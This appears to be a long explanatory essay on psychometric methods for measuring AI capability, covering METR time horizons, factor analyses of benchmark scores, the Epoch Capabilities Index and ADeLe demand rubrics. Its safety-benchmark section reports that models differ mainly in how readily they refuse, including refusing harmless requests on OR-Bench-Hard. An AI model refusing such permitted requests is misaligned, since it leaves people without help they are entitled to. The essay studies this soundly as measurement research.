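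Mathematics probably explains much of this. It is the hardest part of the exam for candidates, and DeepSeek R1 did far better on it than GPT-4o but worse on everything else. So compared with a typical candidate, DeepSeek R1 answered many hard items correctly and many easy ones incorrectly. Under the three-parameter model, the errors on easy items lower its ability estimate, and the correct answers on hard items then do little to raise it because they look like guesses.

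This inference is fair for a school-leaver but poor for DeepSeek R1, which answered 68% of the five-option questions correctly, when guessing would get about 20%. Developers trained that model to reason at length, and mathematics benefits most from such reasoning. The human difficulties accurately describe the order in which people acquire skills, but a language model need not acquire them in that order. When Taschetto and Fileto fitted a separate ability for each of the exam's four subject areas, DeepSeek R1 scored 1.69 in mathematics and GPT-4o scored −0.42.

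The separate scores may be unreliable. Llama 4 Scout answered 27% of the mathematics items correctly and received an ability of 0.80, while Llama 4 Maverick answered 32% correctly and received −0.62. With only about 45 items per subject, a few highly discriminating items can shift the ability estimate a lot, but a gap this large in the wrong direction may be a mistake.

People and models agree fairly well on which subjects are hard. Mathematics was the hardest for candidates and for most of the models, and both did better in history, geography and the other human sciences. The agreement is weaker for models built to reason, such as o3-mini, which got 84% in mathematics and 87% in languages.

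### Human time and the time horizon

Human time is measured in familiar units, unlike an ability of 1.73. In March 2025, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced a measure that uses the time a human expert needs for an item, which METR calls a task, as its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that education researchers had already done something similar for reading with the Lexile Framework.

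The chance that a system succeeds on a task of length t is

P = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

This is the Rasch formula with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty, plus a slope β. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the system should succeed half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. Each system has its own h and β, and t comes from people, so no other system's results affect the estimate.

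The formula gives odds of success of (h/t)^β. If β is 1, a system with a horizon of 4 hours has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, even odds on a four-hour task, and odds of 1 to 4 on a 16-hour task, so its chances of success are 80%, 50% and 20%. If β is 0.5, the chances are 67%, 50% and 33%. The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates, such as 80%. The 4 hours is how long the task takes people, not how long the system works. Systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

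METR fits the curve to results on about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Each system typically attempts each task eight times, though more recently the standard has been six, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. To stop large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single unrelated task.

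The human times come from paid professionals with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Like a new employee or a freelancer, they know the field but not the task, and someone already familiar with the project would often be quicker. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate, as it did for 29% of the tasks according to Nguyen and Fithian. Long tasks are the least likely to have measured times. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had them.

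### How exact the horizons are

People differ a lot in how long they take to do the same task. By comparing repeated attempts, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. For a two-hour task, the range is 40 minutes to six hours. Averaging four successful attempts lowers the factor to about 1.6. Where METR relied on an expert's estimate, the factor is about 4.

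This noise makes the result less precise and also inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. Like the extreme test scores that Kelley's formula corrects, the longest task times in the suite are partly due to chance, and some of them came out too high. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the horizons of the best systems by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

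There is also an error in the other direction, because METR leaves out failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often fail for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after five hours, the task may well take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

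Uncertainty about which tasks to include is even larger. METR recomputes each horizon on many random resamples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Enlarging the task suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models had not changed.

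A few tasks can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose text is public. Nearly all the difference comes from a few machine learning research tasks on which this model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the result mostly illustrates how much a few tasks can change the measured horizon.

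METR's dashboard passed the limit of what its tasks could measure in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR published its next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models were weaker on work that requires judgement. For example, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

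The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. If all the human times were double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length could still distort it, and the long tasks have the fewest measured times.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

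How difficult an hour of human work is for a machine depends on the kind of work, so a single system has different horizons in different domains. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceived the screen poorly. A system with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about one to three minutes when operating a computer by sight. METR's researchers put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

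Even within programming, the benchmark matters. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. Work inside companies is even messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times higher than the companies' figures. METR did not measure these horizons itself, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

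Nguyen and Fithian tested the scale on METR's own tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. The curve rises steadily for very short tasks and for long ones, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any more difficult for an AI system. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

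Their method also predicted success on task families left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures they tried. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The relation between time and difficulty could bend again for tasks longer than those in the suite, which would change what a further doubling means.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated ordinary Rasch abilities for the 26 systems, without converting them into time, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability in software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are somewhat inaccurate.

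Human time also leaves out much of what makes one task harder than another. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that included the model's horizon, which METR then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks on every attempt, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, nearly all of the tasks would have had mixed results, so most of the outcomes depend on something else about the tasks.

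### Errors on easy items

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues (not the group that wrote *Lost in Benchmarks?*) reported in *Nature* that the language models of the time failed more often on items that people find harder. But even the larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, had no range of easy items on which they made no errors. Users therefore could not rely on these models for everything well below their limit, as they could if people and models ranked items by difficulty in the same order.

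Systems have improved greatly since then, but they still make such errors. In a March 2026 analysis, METR noted that language models still occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, failed some that take a person less than 15 minutes. These failures also distort the fitted curve. In training experiments by Kordi and colleagues on smaller models, getting better at hard items often did not improve performance on easy ones. A benchmark of only very hard problems therefore provides little evidence about performance on easy ones.

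Never making an error is a strict standard, however, and people do not meet it either. METR cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Short tests cannot detect failures that rare. In the ENEM study, o3 answered all 45 human sciences questions correctly, but a system that failed 6% of such questions would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

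## One general ability or several

Most of the estimates so far give each system a single ability for a whole test. One number can't describe a difference like the one in the ENEM study, where DeepSeek R1 was far ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics and behind it in everything else. Two, four or 35 numbers could, so analysts need a way to decide how many abilities to estimate from a table of results.

### How analysts count abilities

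They usually start with factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work on correlations between tests. Suppose a single unobserved trait f lies behind every score. The score on test j is then

xⱼ = λⱼ · f + eⱼ,

where the loading λⱼ measures how strongly the test depends on the trait, and eⱼ covers everything peculiar to that test. If the trait and all the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another, tests j and k correlate at exactly λⱼ · λₖ. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Psychometricians call a trait that influences all the tests a general factor.

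A single general factor can't produce every pattern of correlations. Suppose two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8, as do two reading tests, and each mathematics test correlates with each reading test at 0.3. With only one factor, the correlation between two tests would be the product of their loadings on it. Multiplying the two within-subject correlations would then give the product of all four loadings, and so would pairing each mathematics test with a different reading test and multiplying those two correlations. But the first result is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Two factors, one for each subject, fit the correlations if each test has a loading of about 0.89 on its own subject's factor and the factors correlate at 0.375.

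An extra factor almost always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop adding them. In parallel analysis, they keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. They may also use a fit index such as the CFI, for which 0.95 is the conventional minimum, or a criterion that penalises every extra parameter. Or they can check whether the extra factor helps to predict held-back answers. These rules often lead to different numbers of factors. Analysts also choose each factor's name after looking at which tests load on it, so a label like "reasoning" is an interpretation.

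Multidimensional item response models apply the same idea to single right-or-wrong answers. They come in two main kinds. In a compensatory model, a system's abilities add up:

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula and d is the item's difficulty. In a non-compensatory model, the system needs both abilities at once:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a lopsided system has abilities of 2 and −2, a balanced one has 0 and 0, and an item's difficulties are all 0. The compensatory model gives both systems a 50% chance of answering correctly, while the non-compensatory model gives the lopsided system 10% and the balanced one 25%. The non-compensatory model suits translation, since perfect French is of little use to someone who can't write the language they are translating into.

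### From one factor to 35

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tests from HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023. Scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The researchers named these factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability.

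The sample was small and the fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70, although a Bayesian method better suited to small samples gave much the same three factors. A bigger worry is that the reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. The next-highest model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models scored below zero. A test of social bias and a test of spotting toxic comments load on this factor about as strongly as mathematics does, as we would expect if the factor partly reflected whatever those two models happened to be good at.

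With other models and tests, Ilić (2023) found just one general factor.

A more recent result also favours one factor. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions in eight subject areas, and leaderboards often report a score for each area. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson used 29 models and 428 items to check whether the areas correspond to separate abilities, and found almost no sign that they do. Items differed in which models passed them, but an item's subject explained only 3.5% of the main differences. For each of the four areas with at least 50 items, ability estimated from that area alone correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with ability estimated from the whole test.

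They report that a general factor accounts for 99.8% of the items' common variance, but they calculated this from a model that already assumes a single ability. The formula also approaches 100% as the number of items grows. With 428 items, it would give about 98% even if every item had a weak loading of 0.3. The other checks are better evidence, though the models passed only 17% of the items on average, so lucky guesses may have obscured real differences between subjects.

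Planning seems to involve at least two abilities. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 items of eight kinds, about how actions change a described situation and which goals are reachable. Most of the models were tested in three ways, by answering directly, reasoning first, or keeping notes in files, and each combination of model and method counted as a test-taker. The statistical model with the best balance of fit and simplicity had two abilities and was non-compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in the other. A compensatory model, in which it does, fitted hardly better than a model with one ability.

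Huang and colleagues call one ability operational reasoning, which means working out which actions are possible now and what they would change. They call the other structural enumeration, which means working out everything that could or must happen on the way to a goal. Operational reasoning improved with model size and when models reasoned before answering, but structural enumeration barely did. The statistical model with two abilities predicted held-back answers modestly better than the one with a single ability, getting 86.1% right compared with 84.7%.

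The group then ran an experiment, which is rare in this literature. They gave one model a verified list of all the reachable situations for questions about whether a situation is reachable, and its success rate on those questions rose from 57% to 70%. Its estimated ability at structural enumeration rose across the benchmark, while its estimated operational reasoning did not measurably change. When the model had to write a program to produce such a list itself, its success rate fell to 35%. The list may have made the items easier rather than the model more able. Still, one estimate rose without the other within a single model, which correlations across models can't show. It is not known whether much larger models have the same weakness.

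*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the most abilities, describing each of 41 models by 35 mathematical abilities, from algebra to multi-step problem solving. A language model proposed these abilities and experts revised the list; the abilities were not discovered in the data. A language model then marked which abilities each item requires, and experts checked a tenth of its labels. On unseen items, the resulting estimates gave a randomly chosen pass a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure 80 to 89% of the time. Other groups also fix their scales in advance, but they rate how much of each ability an item demands rather than marking only whether it is required.

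These predictions are useful, but they don't show that mathematics consists of 35 abilities. Zhang and colleagues validated each ability by checking that it correlated with success on the items that require it, but a single general ability would also correlate with success on those items. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten items in each of the three benchmarks.

In 2025, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, used principal component analysis to look for structure across whole benchmarks. This method, a relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variance. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. Its weights on tests of computer use and office work had the opposite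 sign to its weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models took the top five places on this component and OpenAI's models the bottom five, hence "Claudiness". Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

### Safety benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

Even tests with the same purpose may not share a general factor. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests and give credit for refusing them. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful and gives credit for answering them. A system that refuses everything would score 100% on HarmBench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, and one that refuses nothing would score the reverse. Both would average 50% across the two tests, so the average would not distinguish them.

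*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports how 192 models did on eight such benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, at −0.67 to −0.77. So these models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If they differed mainly in the second skill, all three correlations would be positive.

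Three factors explained 77% of the variance between models. One, refusal strictness, covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third benchmark of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard loads on it in the opposite direction. The second, truthfulness, is nearly unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, which the researchers call contextual harm, correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. "Ability" is a loose term for these factors, since refusing more does not make a model more able.

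The exact number of factors is uncertain. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while two explained 69%. The CFI passed 0.95 only with three factors. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. When the researchers fitted multidimensional models directly to the 5,055 items on which these AI models' results still varied, two dimensions did best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They treat "at least two" as the firm result.

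If models that score high on one benchmark tend to score low on another, averaging the two cancels part of what they measure. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging all eight benchmarks made the result much easier to estimate from a short test. With 25 random items, the correlation with the models' full ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any deliberate choice of items achieved. But the reversed average gives credit for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness more cleanly at the expense of measuring good behaviour. How much unnecessary refusals should count is a value judgement that people can't make with factor analysis alone.

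### Why the answer depends on who takes the test

These analyses disagree about the number of factors, but they also differ in almost everything else.

| Source | Test-takers | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 2020 to early 2023 | 27 tests from HELM | Three factors |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 benchmark scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One large component, one borderline |
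| Sharma and colleagues | 29 models | 428 items from Humanity's Last Exam | One factor |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 open models, most tested in three ways | 1,040 planning items | Two abilities |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 models | Three mathematics benchmarks | 35 abilities, chosen beforehand |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 models | Eight safety benchmarks | At least two factors, perhaps three |

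There is a general argument that we should expect such disagreement, because a factor structure is population-relative:

1. Factor analysis and multidimensional item response models find factors only in differences between test-takers.
2. If all the tested systems have the same amount of an ability, that ability can't contribute to any difference between them. This covers abilities that they all have in full and abilities that they all lack.
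3. Such an ability therefore produces no factor, however much the items depend on it.
4. Which abilities are shared by all, or missing from all, changes from one population to another.
5. So the number of factors describes a population and a set of tests. It is not a count of the abilities that any one system has.

Arithmetic word problems require reading, but the results of literate adults would show no reading factor, because they can all read the questions. Reading might be the largest factor in the results of six-year-olds.

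Analysts often remove evidence of what models have in common before they begin. Sharma and colleagues started with 513 items and removed 85 that every model had failed. They had to, because an item can't correlate with anything if its scores don't vary. But if those 85 items require an ability that all 29 models lack, it could not have appeared in the results. Including a later model that passes half of them might produce a new factor.

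Separate abilities can also look like one when a sample mixes older and newer models. Suppose mathematics and programming are unrelated within each generation of models, with a standard deviation of 1, but the newer generation is 3 points better at both. In a sample drawn half from each generation, the two abilities correlate at 0.69. An analyst would see a strong general factor, but it would come entirely from companies having improved both abilities over the same period. Epoch AI says of its own data that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

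The factors still describe real differences between today's models, which matter to anyone choosing among them. But a single factor isn't proof that models have a single underlying ability, nor is a missing factor proof that they lack one. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing a more varied set of models, and Burnell and colleagues suggest including versions of a model with parts disabled. Experiments on a single model, like the one by Huang and colleagues, depend less on which other models are in the sample.

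### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI models on a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the two-parameter formula, but with a whole benchmark in place of an item and the success rate over its items in place of a pass or fail:

expected score = σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of its curve. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from a table in which most entries are missing. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no benchmark, but chains of overlapping results tie them together, much as shared test-takers tied together the 50 parts of HellaSwag.

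Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model. At the index's launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Every new result changes the joint fit, so a model's score can change even if that model isn't tested again. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists it at 166.

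According to Epoch AI, equal differences on the index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, comparing the index to IQ and arguing that the modelling assumptions determine its intervals. The objection is sound, because we could stretch the upper half of the scale, bend the benchmarks' curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The order of the models would stay the same, but claims that progress has sped up or slowed down might not hold.

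A harder test for the index is work that it doesn't include. Since October 2026, Epoch AI has given models tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Their index scores were only two points apart in Lee's comparison. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models' successors and four other models. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for employees.

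If one number captured everything that matters, two models with the same number would have the same expected score on any set of tasks. The October tie is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence because it rests on only 11 tasks, by Mantell and Stewart's count. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5, so a real gap of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Such a gap would not be surprising, since the work tasks require gathering context and handling the complications of real work, which many benchmarks leave out.

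The index places models relative to one another and to benchmarks, not relative to what Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of that standard.

### The case for a single scale

The main argument for such an index is that it makes it possible to compare models from different years. A new benchmark may be too hard for nearly every model, and a few years later the best models may all score close to 100%. Measuring progress over five years therefore requires linking tests even though no single model has informative scores on all of them, and this would be much harder with a profile of ten abilities than with one number. Epoch AI describes the method as an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together.

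A single scale also predicts rankings fairly well. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so someone who knows how models rank on programming tests can make a good guess about how they rank in mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models, but that doesn't matter to a buyer comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one.

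The general index is least useful for comparing models with similar scores. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on an index built only from software engineering benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A programmer who relied on the general ranking would have picked the wrong model. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity partly for this reason. This is a sensible compromise, since the general index can track long-run trends while the separate ones help people choose between models of the same generation.

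How well the general number predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks depends on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Claudiness* article describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives success on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but in the contingent one a high index would be a poor guide to performance on a kind of task that no developer had worked on. The article takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A benchmark of very unusual tasks could help settle the question, but outsiders can't tell which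 tasks are unusual for the models because they don't know what the models were trained on.

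## Rating what each task demands and matching it to abilities

Evaluators can also judge how hard an item is by examining it, without first collecting answers or completion times. In the maze example, anyone can count the squares before a system attempts it. Capability-oriented evaluation extends this idea to items that need several abilities. The evaluator rates how much of each ability an item requires, then infers the system's level of each ability from where its success drops as the ratings rise.

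### Working out which ability is missing

When an item requires several abilities, a single failure doesn't show which one the system lacks. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI agent that has to fetch a reward from behind one of three walls in a simulated arena. The agent needs object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. It also has to remember which wall hides the reward and find its way there over ramps. If it fails, it could lack any of these three abilities. But if it does well on other items that require difficult navigation or a good memory, it most likely lacks object permanence.

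We can put numbers on this inference by pretending that an agent either has an ability or lacks it. Suppose that, before we see any results, there is a 50% chance that the agent lacks each of the three abilities. It passes an item 90% of the time if it has every ability the item requires, and 10% of the time otherwise.

| Evidence so far | Lacks object permanence | Lacks navigation | Lacks memory |
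|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fails the hidden-reward item | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Also passes one item that needs only navigation and one that needs only memory | 78% | 16% | 16% |

The failure alone makes all three explanations slightly more likely, and the two passes then make one far more likely than the others. We can also estimate that the agent has a 66% chance of passing a new item that requires navigation and memory but hides nothing, and a 16% chance of passing a new item that requires all three abilities.

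Burden and colleagues call their graded version of this reasoning a measurement layout. It is a network of equations that connects the features of each item to the agent's abilities and predicts whether the agent will pass. They first applied it to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition for agents that find and reach rewards in such an arena. Leaving out some details, the chance of success is

P = σ(N − n) · σ(V − v),

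where σ is the same S-shaped function as before, N and V are the agent's navigation and visual abilities, and n and v are the item's demands. The navigation demand n is higher if the reward is far away or behind the agent, and the visual demand v is higher if the reward is small. The model is non-compensatory, so good eyesight can't make up for poor navigation. The full model also allows for random noise and for a preference for turning left or right.

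Software then infers the abilities that would explain an agent's passes and failures. The estimate doesn't depend on how other agents did. Burden and colleagues did this for 68 competition entries on 69 items. One entry, Juohmaru, passed 54% of the items and did worse as rewards got smaller and more distant, as the model predicts. They estimated its navigation ability at 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08. The uncertainty is large because 69 items are few for estimating several quantities at once. Even so, for entries that passed between 20% and 70% of the items, the ability profiles predicted held-out results better than the overall success rate did.

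Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition entries, so the researchers also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 agents with specified strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on a set of object permanence items. Another team saw only the results and correctly inferred the profiles of about 75% of the agents. When an agent had object permanence but also one particular weakness, the team was especially good at finding that weakness.

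The blind team failed to spot agents that imitated object permanence with a trick, such as going to the place where they last saw the reward. If a trick works on every item that is supposed to require an ability, no analysis of the results can distinguish the trick from the ability. The team also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only when the reward was under a cup, concluding that it lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. This happened because the layout had no variable for the type of item, and the cup items were the only object permanence items without platforms. For the 13 agents built only from features in the layout, the typical error in estimated object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents.

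A measurement layout depends on experts who know what could cause a failure and on test items that vary each cause separately. Burden and colleagues call this need for detailed knowledge the method's biggest challenge. Experts would also have to design new equations for each kind of test, which is impractical for language models because people use them for so many kinds of tasks.

### Eighteen rubrics for any question

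ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", replaces custom equations with one set of rating scales for all text items. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. They took a list of abilities based on research into humans, other animals and AI, and wrote a rubric for each.

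| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences; applied sciences; everyday knowledge |
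| Extraneous demands | Atypicality; volume |

Each rubric describes demand levels from 0 (the item doesn't require the ability) to 5+, with three example items per level. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The intended rule of thumb for every scale is that about one person in 10 can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues derived this rule from education statistics and their own judgement, not by testing people on the items.

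A single item can have very different levels on different scales. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This item might be at level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Atypicality and volume make an item harder without requiring more of any particular ability. An item is atypical if it is unlikely to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. A model may pass a more familiar item from memory. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so it is close to METR's measure of difficulty. A test designer can raise volume by combining easy questions. If a system gets each simple addition right 98% of the time, it will get ten in a row right 82% of the time, even though each addition is as easy as it was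 alone. Zhou and colleagues also record unguessability, the chance that a random guess is wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for an open question.

They applied the rubrics to items from 20 benchmarks, which cover 63 tasks such as chemistry questions, law school admission tests and logic puzzles. They started with 21,996 items and removed any that GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, flagged as wrong, subjective or ambiguous, and any where two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This left 16,108. GPT-4o then read each item alongside each rubric, reasoned step by step, and chose a level, producing 289,944 ratings.

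### How far people agree with the ratings

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated 50 items on each scale, with three people per item. They then discussed large disagreements and settled on a consensus. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 if all ratings are identical and about 0 if raters choose levels at random. The usual minimum for acceptable agreement is 0.7. Agreement between GPT-4o and the consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. Agreement among the people before their discussion averaged 0.83. An index of 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about one level, which is small for many purposes but not trivial on a scale with six levels.

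Some disagreements were much larger. For a question about the results of fertilisation, with ten options, the human consensus put the demand for knowledge of applied sciences at level 0, while GPT-4o put it at level 4. The human raters presumably regarded the question as natural science. GPT-4o may have rated the question's difficulty instead of the kind of knowledge it required.

Five of the paper's authors did the human ratings, so the check shows that people who know the rubrics well can apply them much as GPT-4o does, but not that outsiders would. The raters also reported misreading some terms and lacking the expertise to judge some items. A secondary author of the paper wrote *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post that recommends the method, and warns in it of probable bias.

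The ratings help to show what a benchmark measures, even before any system takes the test. One civil service examination, for example, is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a failure on it is weak evidence of poor reasoning. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish between systems whose ability falls outside that range.

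The ratings can also explain results that seem to show both that a model can reason and that it can't. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues discuss a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to reason. It solves nearly all of GSM8K's word problems, but on OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, it solves 61.8% of the easy half and 13.3% of the hard half. The easy OlymMATH items mostly require reasoning at about level 3, and more of the hard ones require level 4, so we should expect a steep drop if the model's ability lies between those levels.

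### From demand levels to an ability profile

To estimate a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues need to know how its success changes as that demand rises. Ideally they would use items that demand only one ability, but hardly any exist. Their compromise is the dominant-slice rule:

1. For each level from 1 to 5, keep the items at that level on the chosen scale, unless their level on any other scale is higher.
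2. Calculate the system's success rate on the remaining items at each level.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these success rates. Each level has equal weight, or less if it has fewer than 100 items.
4. Take the area under the curve as the system's ability. If the curve starts near 100%, this is almost the same as the level at which success is 50%.

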